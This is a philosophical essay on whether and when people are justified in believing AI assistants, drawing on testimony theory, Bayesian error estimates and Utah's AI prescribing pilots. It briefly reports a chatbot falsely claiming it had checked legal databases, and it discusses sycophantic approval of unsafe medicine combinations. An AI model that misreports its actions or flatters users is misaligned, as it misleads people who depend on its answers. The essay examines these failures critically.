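People already have ways of judging claims from sources they know little about. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, considers five of them and argues that none works fully on chatbots. The paper's examples come from 2023, and some of its argument is now out of date.

One method is to ask whether the source is an authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be one, because it has a model of how people write but no separate model of what they write about. If someone asks it for a chess move, anecdotes about Bobby Fischer may influence the reply along with actual games. Magnus concludes that its output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning that it is produced without regard for truth. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked ChatGPT whether the cases were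 real, it replied that it had double-checked in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting.

Many assistants can now consult outside sources, so that premise no longer holds in general. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that developers connect models to documents and databases, but argue that this makes the systems more convincing without giving them the mechanisms that normally make reliability possible. This need not trouble a reductionist much. She wants evidence that the answers are usually true, and if looking things up makes them true more often, checking them should show it, whatever happens inside the model.

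Magnus also describes the later stages of training as adjusting the quality and tone of answers through human feedback. Developers now also reward answers that a program can verify, so training depends on truth in some areas, though a program can check a sum more easily than advice about a cold remedy. The claim that a chatbot has no model of anything beyond discourse was already disputed. Magnus discusses a model trained only on moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board, and replies that a chatbot's training text is much more mixed. That reply does not apply to Marks and Tegmark's finding that general language models have internal patterns that track whether statements are true.

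Judging by style has fared worse. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so the style is modest evidence of competence. Magnus draws here on the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who distinguish the ability to talk like an expert from the ability to contribute to the subject. These abilities tend to go together in people, but a language model learns to write in an expert's style from text alone, and even the better models write just as fluently when they are wrong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add that a search engine used to give people several documents to compare, whereas an assistant merges its sources into one confident answer, removing disagreements a careful reader might have noticed.

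Readers can also consider whether a claim is plausible. Magnus thinks this works for rejecting answers. For example, ChatGPT once said that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and readers can see from the name alone that this is wrong. Magnus denies that plausibility is a reason to accept an answer, because a chatbot does not distinguish guesses from assertions. This now seems too strong, since assistants often mark answers as uncertain, and researchers can measure how well those warnings match the assistants' mistakes. But considering plausibility would not have helped the woman, because a false yes about a common cold remedy sounds as plausible as a true one.

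Another method is to test a source on things one already knows and, if it does well, believe it about the rest. Magnus calls this calibration, a word that more often means the match between confidence and accuracy. It works for ordinary sources because their knowledge is unlikely to end where the reader's does. In 2023 ChatGPT could explain inductive risk, a much-discussed topic, but went badly wrong about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, whose abbreviated name appears in only a handful of papers. That model is old, but the difficulty may outlast Magnus's explanation of it. Users mostly know about subjects many people have written about, and models have the most text to learn from on those same subjects, so a model's knowledge may tend to end where the user's does.

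Finally, a reader can consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, but that depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Magnus also thinks that someone who is going to consult traditional sources doesn't need the chatbot. This point is weaker now that assistants can find those sources and link to them.

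Magnus does not claim to prove that chatbots can never be trusted, and allows that people might combine the methods or find new ones. One possibility is to work out how much an answer should change a user's mind, given how often the assistant is right.

### How much one answer is worth

Bayes' rule gives the calculation. Suppose that 90% of the pairs of medicines people ask about are safe together. Suppose also that the assistant answers "safe" for 95% of the safe pairs and for 20% of the unsafe ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how the reasoning works. Out of 1,000 pairs, 900 are safe, and the assistant approves 855 of them. The other 100 are unsafe, and it approves 20. So the probability that an approved pair really is safe is:

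(0.9 × 0.95) / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.855 / 0.875 ≈ 0.98

The woman could reasonably have been 90% confident that the pair was safe before she asked, and should be about 98% confident afterwards. That leaves about a one in 44 chance that the pair is unsafe. Whether that is low enough depends on how bad the reaction would be and how easily she could check further.

Much of her confidence comes from knowing that 90% of the pairs are safe. If only half were safe, the same answer would leave her about 83% confident. An assistant that approved every pair would be right 90% of the time but give her no evidence, because she would hear "safe" whether or not the pair was safe. The assistant gives her evidence only if it answers differently when a pair is unsafe, however often it is right.

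Sycophancy makes the assistant's approval weaker evidence. Suppose the woman hints that she expects a yes, and her hint raises the share of unsafe pairs the assistant approves from 20% to 60%. After a yes, her confidence that the pair is safe should then rise only to about 93%.

A second assistant's approval could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, two approvals would take her to about 99.5%. If it always made the same mistakes as the first, she would stay at about 98%. Real assistants presumably fall somewhere between, so Magnus is right to be suspicious of their agreement but may give it too little weight.

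A reductionist will ask where the woman could get these numbers. She might have a rough idea that most remedies on the pharmacy shelf are compatible with most prescriptions, though she probably learned it from other people. The 20% is much harder to estimate. If she has only ever asked about safe pairs, her experience would be the same whether the assistant notices danger or always says yes.

### How much a clean record proves

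Suppose someone checks n of an assistant's answers and finds no errors. If the assistant's true error rate is p and the checks are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate reasonably consistent with the result, which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the error rate were higher, n checks would find no errors less than 5% of the time, which is what it means to say that the rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

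By this rule, a user relying on personal experience needs many checks to show that an assistant's error rate is low. A user who has checked ten answers and found them all correct can rule out only error rates above about 26%. (The rule gives 30%, since it slightly overestimates the limit for small samples.) A hundred checks without an error lower the limit to 3%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

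Few users will check that many answers, but institutions can. In October 2026, Utah allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. For up to 500 patients in the next stage, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case involving a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead reports daily reviews in the second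 stage and weekly sampling in the third.

To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. By the 3/n rule, if 100 patients have no serious events, the rate of such events is below about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which are unlikely to cause serious harm, but it would be little reassurance about a drug that could kill. The agreement target is also loose. A system that disagreed with the physicians on five of the first 100 patients would pass, but it could still disagree with them about 10% of the time in the long run.

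Agreement with physicians also doesn't show that an AI is right, because physicians disagree with one another. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and State of Utah slides report that reviewing clinicians agreed with it as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, and perhaps the most one could expect from such a comparison. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Even so, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* says it is too early for firm conclusions about performance, and the 3/n rule suggests the same caution.

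Patients receive all this evidence as testimony. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, but patients have only the company's word for the figure. They also cannot treat the state's permission as a recommendation, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) expressly states that it is not an endorsement. For the Doctronic pilot, the state has added third-party validation of the reported data, so patients can rely on someone other than the company. This is an improvement if they have reason to think the validator is competent and honest. Nolla's first 100 patients are in a simpler position because two physicians have approved each prescription, and patients can believe them on whatever grounds they have for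 believing doctors.

### Updates and new topics

The 3/n rule applies only if the next answer comes from the same process as the ones already checked and the next question is of the same kind. Nolla's pilot comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. The system chooses only from preapproved treatments and does not handle severe acne. The agreement with the state restricts the company to the uses in its proposal, which can be changed only by a written amendment signed by all parties.

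Even within a pilot, a system's record is weaker evidence about topics it has rarely or never handled. Doctronic's system covers 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 reviews found no errors, the overall error rate would probably be below 0.25%. But that is only six or seven patients per drug on average, so the system could be badly wrong about an uncommon drug without the reviews revealing it. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter requirement, under which a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system can prescribe in that class on its own. Each class then has its own record, and if all 250 renewals are correct, the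 error rate for that class is probably below about 1.2%.

A general-purpose assistant has no such restrictions, so even a long record may contain few questions like the woman's. The company might also have changed the model since she last checked it. Magnus points out that developers adjust chatbots even between major updates, and that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, outsiders cannot tell whether it has improved generally or someone has fixed just that answer.

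An assistant's old record still has some value after an update, because developers usually keep much of what worked. But a new version may be better on the whole and still be worse about some medicines. Suppose a careful user had checked 100 answers about medicines before an update and ten after it, all of them correct. She can put the error rate below about 3% if the old checks still count in full, but only below 26% if they count for nothing. She would need to know what the company had changed to work out where between these figures the limit falls, and Magnus notes that many such details are proprietary.

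## The claim of a default right to believe

Reductionism sets a standard that is hard for people who use AI assistants to meet, since few of them have checked enough answers to know how often an assistant is wrong. Non-reductionists think it is hard for everybody to meet. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham, 2016) describes a man who asks a stranger where she grew up. She says Spokane, and he has no evidence that she is trustworthy and none that she isn't. A reductionist would say he should suspend belief, while a non-reductionist would say he may believe her.

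As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the view, a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if she has no undefeated defeater. She has this default right before she learns anything about the speaker, and she keeps it until something counts against the statement. If the right extended to assistants, the woman with the cold could believe the answer about her medicines without knowing anything about the assistant's record. Whether it does depends on why people have the right, and philosophers have given several explanations.

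### Reid on honesty and belief

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Hume, thought that nature had given people complementary tendencies to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. People also have some sense of when to distrust a speaker. A hearer who follows these tendencies usually forms true beliefs, even if she has never thought about why.

Reid cited children as evidence that people do not learn to believe others by finding that testimony is accurate. If they did, they would believe more readily as they gained experience, but small children believe nearly everything and adults are more selective. In a modern version of the point, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Plantinga describes a five-year-old whose father tells him that Australia is a large country. The child just believes it, without reasoning that his father has usually been right before.

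James Van Cleve, a reductionist, replies that young children's beliefs are justified only in a practical sense. This seems harsh, but Reid's observation does not refute it, because a natural tendency can still mislead. Children's tendency to believe what they are told is worth having only because the people they listen to mostly tell the truth.

Assistants lack the natural honesty that Reid paired with our tendency to believe. Users still tend to believe what they are told, and fluent prose probably triggers that tendency. A person usually needs a motive to say something she thinks is false, but a language model can produce a falsehood without one, just because its training text had little on the subject. Training can supply a substitute for natural honesty where developers reward correct answers. A follower of Reid could add that users need not know about this training, any more than a child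 needs to know why her parents are honest. That seems right, but it gives users a default right to believe only on subjects where the training worked, and they can't easily tell which those are.

Other non-reductionists compare testimony with sight. People may believe their eyes without first proving that their eyes are reliable, and on this view they may believe speakers in the same way. Paul Faulkner objects that people can lie and objects cannot. Green replies that a speaker could be a reliable robot with no freedom to deceive, and that treating a speaker as a kind of telescope should make no difference to how her words support belief. Faulkner's objection would not apply to assistants if they have no intentions, because they could not lie. But lying is not the main worry about assistants, and a new device differs from a person's own eyes because someone who picked up an unfamiliar optical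 instrument would want some sign that it showed things as they are.

### Coady on what a language requires

Coady argued that most of a community's testimony must be true, because otherwise nobody could learn or understand its language, and there would be no language to testify in. He imagined Martians whose reports do not match the facts. A visitor trying to learn Martian would hear the word for "tree" where there were no trees, and could never find out what it meant. Martian children would presumably have the same trouble.

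Coady's argument draws heavily on Donald Davidson, who held that we can interpret speakers only by assuming they are mostly right. Graham and Plantinga, though both non-reductionists, deny that interpretation requires reliable testimony. Members of a community might settle the meanings of their words through honest talk about bread and rain and still mislead one another about illness. Coady would then have shown only that people are reliable about the subjects from which they learn to speak.

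Coady's argument does not carry over to assistants. English speakers have already settled what English words mean, so an assistant can be intelligible without being truthful. A developer could train a model to answer every question about medicines wrongly, and users would still understand each answer. They would also understand a single human liar, but a human stranger at least belongs to the community whose reports the argument covers.

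### Burge on intelligible statements

In 1993 Tyler Burge proposed the Acceptance Principle, under which a person is entitled to accept any statement that she understands and that a speaker presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* explains that an entitlement supports a belief even if the believer doesn't understand that support or have access to it. For example, a child is entitled to believe what she sees, although she couldn't say what makes her eyesight trustworthy.

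Burge argued that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because making one takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons. A rational source is in turn a sign of truth, because a rational being has ways of finding things out that usually work and does not normally make claims about matters outside its competence. Either sign can mislead in a particular case, but in his view a hearer may rely on them until she has a reason not to.

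Rational people also lie when it suits them, and Graham admits he was long puzzled by how Burge could answer this objection. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth to others, whatever the speaker's own interests. Someone who lies for gain may be acting sensibly from her own point of view, but her reason is failing in that function. A hearer may presume that a speaker's reason is not failing in this way unless she has evidence that it is.

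Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts this argument for it, because a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. Rabbits have mechanisms for detecting danger, which keep them alive even if most of the alarms are false. Reason could have the function of presenting truth and still present it only some of the time. Also, much of what people report comes from perception, and by 2003 Burge had given up the claim that perception is necessarily reliable. Finally, reason might have the function of supporting truth in a person's own thinking but not of passing it on to others. If Graham is right, the default right probably rests on facts about human social life that could have been different.

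Burge's argument is not limited to humans. Graham notes that the source could be a Martian or an intelligent blob. But the step from intelligibility to reason is less secure for an assistant, even though the argument might seem to fit assistants better than Reid's or Coady's. Until recently, only a reasoner could produce long intelligible texts on demand. If an assistant is not a reasoner, intelligible text is a weaker sign of reason than it used to be. One could treat the people who wrote the training text as the rational source, but an assistant can combine their phrases into a claim about two medicines that none of them made. If the assistant does reason, it may not present the truth regardless of other interests, because training on human ratings could produce a system that reasons quite well towards an answer the user will like.

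Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, would reject the argument at an even earlier step. They hold that a model's words could have literal meaning only if certain intentions lay behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. On this view the woman only seems to understand the answer, but that may be enough to entitle her to believe it. Graham's restatement of the principle covers anyone who takes herself to have understood a statement, and would apply even to a brain in a vat that nobody was really talking to.

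Burge ties entitlement to reliability in normal conditions, which Graham takes to be roughly the conditions in which people acquired the ability in question. Someone whose conditions change without her noticing keeps her entitlement. So a person who reads an AI-written paragraph above her search results and thinks a human wrote it may be entitled to believe it. The woman with the cold, however, knows that she is asking a machine. People acquired their ability to understand speech by listening to other people, both as a species and as children, so she has some reason to think that she is no longer in normal conditions. The case may be more complicated for children who learn to talk partly by talking to assistants, because assistants are part of the conditions in which they acquire the ability.

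### Burge on computer proof

Burge applied his ideas to machines in a 1998 paper, *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds*. It concerns the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 basic cases and had a computer check them, a calculation too long for any person to follow. Some philosophers concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem by experiment, since they were relying on evidence that the computer worked.

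Burge disagreed, and regarded the computer as a resource similar to memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof relies on her memory of having proved an earlier step. She is not running an experiment on her brain, and she does not have to test her memory first. She may rely on it because reasoning depends on it, until she has some reason to think it is failing. Similarly, Appel and Haken could accept the computer's output by default, although news of a malfunction would have been a defeater.

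At the time, Burge also thought that knowledge gained in this way could be a priori, meaning that its support does not come from sense experience. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that Burge had abandoned this view by 2011 and now thinks that what people learn from others always has some support from experience. The default right does not depend on the earlier view, because a hearer can also be entitled to rely on her eyes and ears.

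It is doubtful whether assistants qualify as resources of this kind. Appel and Haken's program followed a procedure that they understood and could have carried out by hand, given enough time, so it makes sense to call the program an extension of their reasoning. Nobody can describe in the same way how a language model gets from a question about two medicines to the answer "yes". In mathematics, a model can write its proof in a form that an ordinary proof-checking program can verify, and mathematicians can then rely by default on the checker rather than the model. Advice about a cold remedy comes with no such proof. An assistant that looked up both drugs in an interaction database would come closer to this, but the woman would still depend on it to look up the right drugs and report the result correctly.

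### Giving one's word

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think a speaker's assurance justifies the hearer in believing what she says. When someone tells a friend that the ice-cream shop is open, she gives a sign that it is, but she also takes responsibility for the truth of what she says and invites the friend to trust her. In Hinchman's account of telling, the speaker intends the hearer to gain a reason for belief by recognising that intention. Defenders of the view conclude that an assurance is not evidence, because a speaker can only give one intentionally. A fingerprint at the shop is evidence that someone was there even if he left it by accident.

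Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who overhears the friend's conversation unnoticed. She has the same background information about the speaker as the friend does, and she too believes that the shop is open. Only the friend received an assurance, but it is hard to see why Evelyn's belief should be any less justified. Hinchman's conditions also seem too demanding for young children. Psychologists have found that children cannot recognise thoughts about other people's thoughts until about five or six, but they learn from their parents long before that.

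Many philosophers think an assistant has no intentions and cannot take responsibility for a statement. If they are right, it cannot give the woman an assurance. Evelyn isn't given one either, but she overhears a person giving her word to somebody else, which is some indication that the person was being careful. The woman lacks even that indication, because nobody has given an assurance to anyone. She can still use any evidence she has that such answers tend to be true, but that is what a reductionist would tell her to do.

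### Honesty as a social norm

Speakers and hearers often want different things. *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms* (Graham, 2012) discusses Faulkner's "testimony game", in which the hearer wants the truth and the speaker wants to influence the hearer. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both would do better if they cooperated, but neither seems to have a selfish reason to. Social norms may solve this problem. In *Norms of Trust*, Faulkner argues that people have norms of telling the truth and of believing one another, and that believing people can be reasonable as well as polite if truth-telling is the norm.

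In *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms*, Graham (2014) points out that scientists use "norm" to mean what usually happens, while philosophers use it to mean what ought to happen. The argument for a default right to believe needs both meanings. Speakers ought to be honest, and because most of them have absorbed this rule, they usually are. Mona Simion compares the arrangement to a social contract. Because speakers are party to the contract, they comply with its rules by default, so hearers are entitled to believe them by default.

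Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, argue that testimony makes sense only within human social norms, which generative AI lacks. A person caught misleading others loses credibility and the other benefits of being trusted. They do not deny that a machine can be right, and they mention a boy who had seen 17 doctors about chronic pain and received an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. But his mother could not have relied on a speaker's norm of honesty to presume that the answer was true.

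Norms do apply to the companies that build assistants, but they are of a different kind. A pharmacist is expected to take care over each thing she tells a customer. If the standards for a company concern its product as a whole, it could meet all of them while selling an assistant that answers one question in fifty wrongly. According to Simion's argument, hearers have a right to presume that a particular statement complies with the rules for making statements, but a company's good conduct does not give users the same right about a particular answer.

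### The alien notebook

Critics think that a default right would make people gullible even about human speakers. In one of Lackey's cases, someone sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to contain a report, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. She has no reason to doubt the report, but she also has no reason to think that the aliens are honest, that they aren't being ironic, or even that the marks on the page are English. If a hearer needs only to lack defeaters, she may justifiably believe the report, but Lackey thinks believing it would plainly be irrational.

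Some non-reductionists disagree about the case. Burge's argument makes no exception for aliens, so it appears to support believing the notebook. Green compares the case to one involving sight, in which someone suddenly finds herself in a strange place and sees objects through what looks like a window. It could be a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away, and she has no evidence either way, but many philosophers would say she may believe what she sees. The comparison is not quite fair, because she has a lifetime of experience with windows but none with alien writing.

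Another objection adapts Laurence BonJour's example of a man who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that it is reliable. BonJour argued that if evidence against the power would make the man's beliefs unjustified, so should having no evidence at all. The same reasoning would turn non-reductionism about testimony into reductionism. Green answers with the law of fraud. A victim can claim to have relied justifiably on a fraudster without having had evidence that the fraudster was reliable, but not after ignoring warning signs. This supports the default right, though perhaps not by much, because courts also have to decide who should bear the loss and may be lenient with a careless victim for that reason.

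A new user of an assistant is a little like the finder of the notebook, because she is reading fluent English from a source quite unlike the people she is used to. A regular user is better placed, because she has seen how earlier answers turned out and knows that other people find them useful. But these are positive reasons for belief, so a defender of the default right cannot use them to show that she needs no such reasons.

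### Staying alert

Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson answer the charge of gullibility by requiring the hearer not only to have no defeater but also to be alert enough to notice any signs of unreliability. Quinn, in another of Lackey's cases, fails this test because he is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes anything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes it, but he would have believed it just as firmly if he had strong evidence that Kevin was joking. Fricker objects that anyone who requires hearers to monitor speakers has given up the default right, although this may be largely a dispute about labels.

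Alertness protects a hearer only if falsehoods tend to leave signs. A hallucinated answer can read exactly like a true one, so a user could study the wording carefully and still notice nothing. She might still meet Goldberg and Henderson's requirement, since she would have noticed a sign if there had been one. But if the requirement is that easy to meet, it is a weak answer to the charge of gullibility.

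The woman with the cold can also look for warning signs outside the answer's wording. She might notice that she had phrased her question as if hoping for a yes, or that the link under the answer led to a page about a different drug. She might rephrase the question to see whether the answer changed. But to watch for such signs, she would need some idea of how assistants go wrong, and someone who has only ever talked to people has had little chance to learn this. Experiments can show how often users catch errors in practice.

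### Knowing that assistants make things up

Many users have heard that assistants sometimes invent facts. If this is a defeater for every answer an assistant gives, a default right to believe what assistants say would be of little use to these users.

It cannot be a defeater merely because it reveals some errors. Everyone knows that people sometimes lie and misremember, and non-reductionists still think we may believe a stranger about Spokane. How much it matters depends on how common the errors are and where they occur. If a user knew that an assistant was wrong about one common medicine in a thousand, she would have little reason to doubt a particular answer, though she might still want to check before taking a dangerous drug. If she knew that it invented half of its references to obscure court cases, she would have good reason to doubt any of them.

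Most users know that AI assistants make errors but not how often. They are like a nurse who learns that some of the thermometers in a drawer are broken, but not whether it is one in a hundred or one in three. It would be strange for her to go on taking temperatures as though she had heard nothing. What she has learned weakens her grounds for believing any particular reading, even though it doesn't suggest that the reading is too high or too low. Warnings that assistants make errors seem to have the same effect. They are a defeater for a user who knows nothing else about how reliable the assistant is, and a weaker one for a user who knows that it does well on the kind of question she is asking.

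A user can overcome this defeater by learning more, for example that a hospital has tested the assistant on common medicines and found few mistakes. But this is the sort of positive reason that a reductionist already requires. The main difference is that a non-reductionist could let her rely on the hospital's word by default, whereas a reductionist would want her to have independent reasons for believing it. The two theories differ more sharply about people who have not heard the warnings, such as a child, or someone who does not realise that a machine wrote the text she is reading.

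### Dividing the work between hearer and speaker

*On testimonial knowledge and its functions* (Croce, 2022) discusses a dilemma for theories of testimony. Knowledge from testimony is too hard to get if hearers always need independent evidence, and too easy if they never need it. In the second case, a detective could simply take an uncooperative witness's word.

John Greco tries to escape the dilemma by asking what an exchange is for. The detective is deciding whether to let new information into the community, so he needs evidence that the witness is reliable. A parent who tells a child that there is milk in the fridge is passing on information the community already has, so the child may just believe it. The woman's case looks more like the child's if pharmacologists already know whether the two medicines are compatible. But an assistant that hallucinates introduces a new claim while appearing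 to pass on existing information, and she cannot tell from the answer whether this has happened.

Croce objects that Greco's distinction depends on where one draws the community's boundary. For example, a job applicant's work history is new to the recruiter but not to the applicant's former colleagues. Croce also says that when doctors prescribe treatments, people expect the hearer to do some checking. If that is right, the default right to believe may be weak for medical advice even when a human gives it.

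On Lackey's own view, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the speaker is reliable and the hearer has independent reasons good enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. Because the speaker must be reliable, the hearer's reasons can be much weaker than a reductionist would demand, and Lackey thinks that even young children can have them. The finder of the notebook has no such reasons, so she is not justified in believing it. Both requirements can apply to an assistant and its user, whether or not the assistant's answers count as testimony.

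Suppose the woman has used the assistant for months, its answers have mostly worked out, and she knows that her medicine is a common one. This is probably enough to make relying on it not irrational, though it falls well short of showing that the error rate is low. Her belief is then justified if the assistant is in fact reliable on questions like hers, worded as she worded hers, and unjustified otherwise, even if the answer happens to be true. Someone who knew only that assistants write fluent English would not be justified, however accurate the assistant was.

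These verdicts seem sensible, but they have a drawback. Two women with the same experience of the same assistant could ask it the same question and read the same answer. If an update the night before had made one woman's version worse, only the other woman would be justified in believing the answer, and neither could tell which of them that was. A reductionist would say that they have equally good reasons and so are equally justified. Lackey could answer that they have been equally careful and deserve no blame, but that one of them is relying on a source that no longer supports her belief.

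## Justification from reliability alone

Lackey requires a reliable speaker and a hearer who has at least some reason to rely on that speaker. Reliabilists drop the requirement on the hearer. They think a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. On this view, the woman with the cold doesn't need a record of past checks or a theory about why speakers are honest. Her belief is justified if asking the assistant is a reliable way to find out about medicines.

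### Goldman's reliabilism

Alvin Goldman proposed the theory in 1979. As Durán and Formanek put it in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. For example, Peter is justified in believing that 2 + 2 = 4 because counting small numbers usually gives the right result. To count as reliable, a process must tend to produce a high proportion of true beliefs, not just have worked once.

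Goldman later used an espresso machine to explain why reliability is worth having. When a good cup comes from a reliable machine, another good cup tomorrow is more likely than when a bad machine produced the first one by luck. Similarly, a woman who tosses a coin about her medicines may form a true belief tonight, but the coin won't make her any more likely to be right about the next prescription.

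Reliabilism easily explains how young children can have justified beliefs without being able to defend them. BonJour's clairvoyant, who has a reliable power but no evidence that it is reliable, is a harder case. Reliabilism seems to imply that his beliefs are justified, but many philosophers find them irrational. A similar problem arises for a user who believes everything a reliable assistant says because she likes its name.

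Goldman's 1979 paper contains a qualification that helps a little. A belief is unjustified if another reliable process was available to the person and using it as well would have led her not to hold the belief. If the leaflet in the box warns against the combination, the woman's belief is unjustified however reliable the assistant is, because she could have read the leaflet. If the leaflet approves the combination, leaving it unread doesn't affect her justification. But it is hard to say which processes count as available, since anyone with a phone could consult dozens of reliable sources on almost any question.

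### Durán on opaque algorithms

Philosophers of science faced a similar problem with computer simulations before chatbots existed. Paul Humphreys called a process "essentially epistemically opaque" to a person if, given her nature, she could not know every step that matters to its result. Large simulations are opaque because no human could follow all the calculations. If scientists had to check every step, they could never be justified in believing the output.

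Durán and Formanek answer with what they call computational reliabilism. Researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and they can establish its reliability from the outside. They can verify that the program correctly solves the intended equations, validate its results against measurements, and change the model's structure to see whether a result survives. They can also draw on the past successes and failures of the methods used, and on expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

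The theory departs from Goldman's in one respect, since Goldman did not require anyone to show that a reliable process is reliable. Scientists put a great deal of effort into showing this, so Durán and Formanek say that a researcher who relies on a testing procedure owes reasons for thinking it reliable. Those reasons will presumably rest on other procedures, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. The woman would not have to give such reasons, but whoever tested the assistant would.

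Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence for reliability into three kinds: technical performance, such as accuracy and error rates; how well the algorithm incorporates existing scientific knowledge; and how it fares in debate, testing and replication by other people. No single indicator is decisive, and the weight of each depends on what the algorithm is for.

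Many people would rather look inside the algorithm. For example, researchers used a program from BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A defender of transparency would justify the researchers' belief by tracing how the program got from its data to the drug. Durán objects that such a trace explains why the program gave this output but doesn't show that the output is true, and that using the functions that produced a result to justify it is circular.

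Durán's example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify the men in about 1,850 ID photographs as criminals or non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently learned something real about the photographs. One could work out which facial features led to each classification and still have no good reason to think that a particular man was a criminal.

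Durán also takes this case to show that accuracy isn't enough for reliability, because the network ignored everything known about crime and how societies define it. This is an odd claim for a reliabilist, since Goldman's theory would count the resulting beliefs as justified, however strange the method, if the network picked out criminals correctly nearly every time, including among people it had never seen. It makes more sense to treat background knowledge as evidence about whether a network's accuracy will hold up on other data. Durán doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces, and what is known about crime gives good reason for that doubt.

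Computational reliabilism calls for a large body of favourable experience with the software, and *Establishing trust in automated reasoning* (2023) objects that only mature software can have this. Experience with AI assistants accumulates quickly because so many people use them, but companies also replace them quickly.

### Koskinen on who answers for the results

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists need more than reliability. Members of a large team, such as Hardwig's 99 physicists, cannot check all of one another's work, so they have to trust their colleagues not to invent data, cut corners or steal ideas. They can place this kind of trust only in someone who can be held to account. Instruments used to fit this picture, because a biologist who does not understand her microscope can trust the people who built it and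 do understand it. But nobody, including the developers, fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, so Koskinen concludes that nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.

Koskinen illustrates the danger with a sticker designed by Tom Brown and colleagues. To people it looks like a small psychedelic jumble of colours, but it makes image classifiers label any picture containing it as a toaster. A scientist would probably notice if her software labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she might miss an equally serious mistake that looked more plausible. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use opaque systems, but objects that their account conflates trust with reliance and leaves out responsibility.

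Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that "taking responsibility" for a system can mean either fully understanding its inner workings or being able to design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. Peters thinks full understanding is too much to require. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, although nobody understands everything that goes on in the child's brain. Scientists do not fully understand their own thinking either, so under the stricter meaning they could not be responsible for their own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would let AI companies escape responsibility for products they chose to build.

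The example of the child shows that people can answer for harm without understanding what caused it, but not that anyone should believe the child. His parents will pay for a window he breaks, but they do not vouch for what he says about medicines. Peters's weaker meaning is more useful to a hearer, because monitoring and control can make a system's outputs accurate, though that comes close to saying that reliability is what matters. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters says that Koskinen's 2024 response denies both that developers can be epistemically responsible for an opaque system's processing and that explanatory software can supply public reasons for its outputs.

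*Of opaque oracles* gives a better reply, using the example of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists need experimental evidence that the system is reliable for the kind of protein in question, and they must be able to trust the researchers who tested it. They do not need to trust the system itself or find someone who understands everything it has learned. This keeps Koskinen's point that science depends on accountable people, but those people are now the researchers who test the system.

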